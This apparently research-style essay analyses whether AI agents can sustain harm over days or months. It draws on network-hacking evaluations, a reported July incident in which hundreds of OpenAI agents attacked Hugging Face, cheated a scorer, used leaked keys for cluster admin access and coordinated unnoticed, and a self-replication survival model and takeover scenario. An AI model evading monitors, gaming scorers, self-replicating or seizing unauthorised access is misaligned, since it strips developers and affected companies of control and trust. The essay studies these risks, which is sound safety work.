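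The test conditions limit what we can conclude from these results. The institute switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use, so an ordinary customer could not expect the same help from the models. This matters less for autonomous harm during development, because companies also test models with safeguards off. The models were also told to break in, so their success shows that they can do this, but not whether they would try it unasked.

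Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains the other limits of the test. The network had automatic security controls, but no security team was watching or responding, so the test can't show whether the models could have avoided detection or kept their access. Because of a setup error, the models started with more internal access than the institute intended, like an attacker who already had a foothold, but they had no login credentials. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search.

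The lack of a security team probably matters most, because patience is a large advantage when nobody detects failed attempts, as in the simple model of repeated break-ins. A team that noticed the intruder in the third hour could have stopped the attack before the other twelve.

Results from another evaluator also suggest some caution. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware, in which GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra solved none of the challenges in the top category, "Elite".

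### Days of coordinated effort

The July attack on Hugging Face is a real case of harm that took days. The company's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions by the attackers, dated from 9 to 13 July, and estimated that the agents spent roughly two and a half days inside its systems. Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit* quotes these figures from Hugging Face's account, which describes thousands of small decisions made across "short-lived sandbox environments".

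About 700 agents took part, so the average is 25 recovered actions per agent. Some agents surely did far more than others, and the investigators may not have recovered everything. Still, the attack could last for days without every agent working that long. Most agents stopped on 12 July, and the rest continued until Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*. The last recovered action came almost 37 hours after the coordinators stopped.

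The damage was limited. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* reports that the agents reached five customer datasets, apparently related to the tests they were taking, and that Hugging Face found no evidence that they had altered its public models or software. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that they also compromised credentials on four other platforms.

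The length of the attack depended partly on the people who should have been watching. The Decoder reports that at least a week passed between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's discovery that its own models were responsible. According to Reuters' sources, cited in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), OpenAI noticed only after someone had notified the FBI. The agents therefore showed that they could sustain an attack for days when their developer wasn't stopping them, which is easier than sustaining one against a developer who is.

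### Months without human support

To survive for months, an AI system would have to obtain money or computing power, keep a model running on computers its developers don't control, and recover whenever someone removed it. RepliBench, a set of tests that the AI Security Institute published in April 2025, tests abilities like these separately. The models of the time passed many of the tests but had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would keep running reliably. The institute concluded that these models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

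Those results are out of date, since the best model tested was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Results on separate parts also overstate what an agent could do from start to finish. If it completed each of four parts 80% of the time, independently of the others, it would complete all four only 41% of the time. Zero Energy covers even less of the problem, because the runs ended once the models had taken over the network. According to The Decoder's summary, METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions. Some of these were escapes from sandboxes, but an escape does not show that an agent could sustain itself for months afterwards.

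Copying would make survival much easier. Suppose defenders remove each running copy of an agent at an average rate $d$ per day, and each copy starts new ones at an average rate $b$ per day. If all of this happens independently, the chance that at least one copy is still running after $t$ days is

$P(t) = \dfrac{b-d}{b-d\,e^{-(b-d)t}}$

With a removal rate of 5% a day, this gives:

| New copies per copy per day | Chance that any copy survives 90 days |
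|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.04 | 12% |
| 0.10 | 50% |

In the middle row, defenders remove copies faster than the copies multiply, so the last one will disappear eventually, but it may take a long time. These rates are invented, and the assumption of independence favours the agents, because copies of one agent resemble each other and a company that has identified one can search for the rest. But a removal rate of 5% a day requires someone to be looking, and in July OpenAI went at least a week without noticing its agents.

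### What remains of the safety argument

Harms that take months still seem to require a lasting purpose, although a group of agents or a harness could maintain it instead of a single run. Nobody has shown that current agents could maintain one for that long in secret. The argument that limits on persistence provide safety is therefore strongest for these harms, which are also the ones that people who fear losing control of AI worry about most.

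The assumption that agents will not improve much soon has the least support. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the AI Security Institute's earlier simulated network, a small, weakly defended one with a planted route. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, later failed every attempt at Zero Energy, but by November two newer OpenAI models succeeded in every run that finished.

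The institute believes its results support OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as "Critical" for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can qualify by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when told only the goal. To survive independently for months, a model would also need other abilities, such as earning money, and progress in hacking doesn't guarantee progress in those. But a safety case that depends on models staying as they are would need rewriting every few months.

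### How short-lived agents contribute to lasting harm

A person can supply the purpose an agent lacks, as in the email fraud that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. The matplotlib case is closer to autonomous harm because, if the operator is telling the truth, they kept the agent going but did not intend the attack.

A harness can do the same with no person involved. Suppose the forum agent saves a mistaken note that every question about old files is spam and should be reported to the moderators. Every half hour, the agent starts, reads the note, reports any new questions about old files and stops. No run lasts more than a minute, but within days the agent may have got several innocent people banned. Stopping one run would achieve little because the next would start from the same note, so someone has to correct the note or delete the timer.

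Other agents can also use what a stopped agent leaves behind. 80,000 Hours reports that after the Hugging Face attack, agents in a separate evaluation found access keys that the first group had left in shared storage. They used the keys to gain administrator access to one of OpenAI's computing clusters, which finally set off the company's alarm on 19 July. The first group need not have planned for this. To end this kind of harm, people must change the keys and clear the storage as well as stop the agents.

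### Forgetting a plan or a prohibition

Forgetting can protect people from an agent that has formed a harmful plan. Deception requires the agent to remember what it has told to whom. Suppose a secret plan depends on four of these details, and each summary of the transcript preserves each detail with probability 0.95. After ten summaries, all four details survive only 13% of the time ($0.95^{40}$), while an aim that depends on one detail survives 60% of the time. An agent could avoid this loss by writing the plan in its notes, but people could then find it.

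That protection has gaps. It works only if someone reads the notes, and in July the agents' messages accumulated for days before OpenAI acted. A harmful plan also doesn't have to carry over between runs if each new run would arrive at it again, as probably happened with the July message boards. Forgetting can also hinder an investigation, because an agent that no longer remembers what it did can't give an honest account of it, and investigators then depend on the session log.

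The hazard is that an agent may forget a prohibition but remember its task. Salle and colleagues found loss rates of 6% for instructions about what to build and 37% for instructions about what to leave alone. If the losses are independent, an agent given one instruction of each kind would keep the task and lose the prohibition about 35% of the time ($0.94 \times 0.37$). The reverse would happen about 4% of the time ($0.06 \times 0.63$). Ordinary forgetting would therefore produce the dangerous combination about nine times as often as the harmless one.

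Whether forgetting makes an agent safer on balance therefore depends on where the danger comes from. If the agent's assignment is harmless and its safety depends on rules in the context, forgetting is mostly bad. Forgetting helps more when the agent has developed a complicated aim of its own that no rule in the context effectively forbids. Most agents today are probably in the first situation, so more reliable memory should prevent more accidents than it causes. That could change if secret plans became common.

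Newer models may already forget less. OpenAI acknowledges that models before GPT-6 Astra sometimes treated a user's later message as a new goal and lost track of the original request or earlier constraints. It describes Astra as better at adding new requirements without dropping the broader task. If so, Astra should break fewer rules because it forgot them, but it should also be less likely to lose track of a harmful goal.

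### How much the July attack shows

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, thinks the July attack brought the longest-lasting harms much closer. In an August post quoted in Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, Cotra wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Cotra was judging how far agents' behaviour had moved since the simpler cheating of six months earlier, not estimating the probability of a takeover.

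Cotra's argument centres on a *rogue deployment*, a group of agents that keeps running inside an AI company without the company's knowledge or control. Another jump of the same size in the agents' numbers, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could make them want to maintain one. Cotra expected the best agents to be capable of this within six months, by about the end of February 2027. They might then bring newer models into the group and weaken the systems meant to detect them. As the company handed over more of its work, the group could gain control of the development of later models.

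The forecast about capability looks more plausible after Zero Energy than it did in August. The step about motives is harder to assess. Most of the July agents wanted information about how the test was scored, and an agent that cares only about its score has little reason to keep running after the test. Their attempts to falsify their records, which mostly failed, targeted an automatic scorer, not people. But some agents gave up their own chances in order to help the group, which is how agents with an aim that outlasts a single run would behave. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that this emergent cooperation was the whole reason the attack was a wake-up call. He worries that AI systems coordinate better than people and act much faster.

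It is not publicly known whether a rogue deployment has already happened. METR's investigation covered events up to 13 July, and the agents gained control of OpenAI's research cluster between then and 19 July. Patel, also quoted by Platformer, points out that they could have set up a lasting deployment or copied their own weights out of the company then. He doubts they did, because "we'd see the fires from space by now". That is a good reason to doubt that reckless agents are still running somewhere, but a much weaker one for agents that avoid attention, which Cotra expects next.

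Several security specialists had reacted more calmly to the attack in July, before METR published its findings. They were not answering Cotra, but their arguments still apply to parts of Cotra's case. *Some Thoughts on the OpenAI/HuggingFace Incident* (Hamiel, 2026) points out that the attack was noisy, with more than 17,000 recorded events that defenders could have used to detect it. It also assumes that the attack's cost was "astronomical" and argues that real attackers would often find cheaper methods. The Zero Energy runs, which had a median cost of $168, weaken the point about cost, though hundreds of agents working for days must have cost far more. The runs do not weaken the point about noise, because nobody was monitoring for intruders in that test.

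Willison (2026) cites the software developer Martin Alderson's observation that Hugging Face is unusually exposed because its business requires it to run code and models from strangers. An agent might be less successful against a bank. Recorded Future adds that the techniques were largely familiar from human attacks, and treats the incident as a failure of control as well as an advance in capability. This fits Kapoor and Narayanan's view that known precautions would have prevented the attack.

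Mogull (2026), in *The Model Did Exactly What We Asked*, argued that the model was pursuing the objective it had been given and had not turned on people. But METR later found that the agents could already work out the answers to their exercises and were trying to fool the scorer, which nobody had asked them to do. Mogull still seems right that the agents showed little sign of hostility. Cotra's argument doesn't require hostility, though, because agents that want a high score could have reason to disable the people and systems that check it.

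The disagreement is therefore mostly about what happens under competent supervision. Everyone can accept that hundreds of agents sustained an attack for days while nobody stopped them. Cotra expects future agents to hide better and to weaken their supervisors, whereas Hamiel expects defenders to use the noise that agents make. There is some support for Hamiel's position. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), AI-assisted detection first revealed the attack, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

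### Evidence that would change the estimates

Cotra's estimate should fall if outside investigators examined OpenAI's systems for the days after 13 July and found that no agents had kept unauthorised access. It should also fall if ordinary monitoring caught groups of newer agents within minutes in a copy of the July situation, or if those agents did not try to cheat together at all. A negative result would be most convincing if the agents were as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra and had days to work.

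Those who think the attack shows less should become more worried if a group of agents is found to have run unnoticed inside a company for weeks. They should also become more worried if agents in a test keep their access to a simulated network despite an active security team, or complete every part of independent survival in one continuous trial. The AI Security Institute plans to test models on Zero Energy from two starting points, one outside the network and one with an existing foothold. This will separate the ability to break in from the ability to move around inside, but we would learn more about persistence if the tests added defenders.

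Evidence about motives will be harder to get. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved in an incident, search their training data for similar behaviour, and find out whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. If investigators traced the July cooperation to one part of training, and the cooperation disappeared when developers removed that part, the attack would be weaker evidence about agents in general. The main July model is no longer available, so researchers may have to do this work with a different one.

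A lack of further reports would not be very reassuring. In Fortune (2026), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, points out that the public knows about the July attack only because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it. No policy then in force for managing the risks of advanced models required either company to tell the public or the government.
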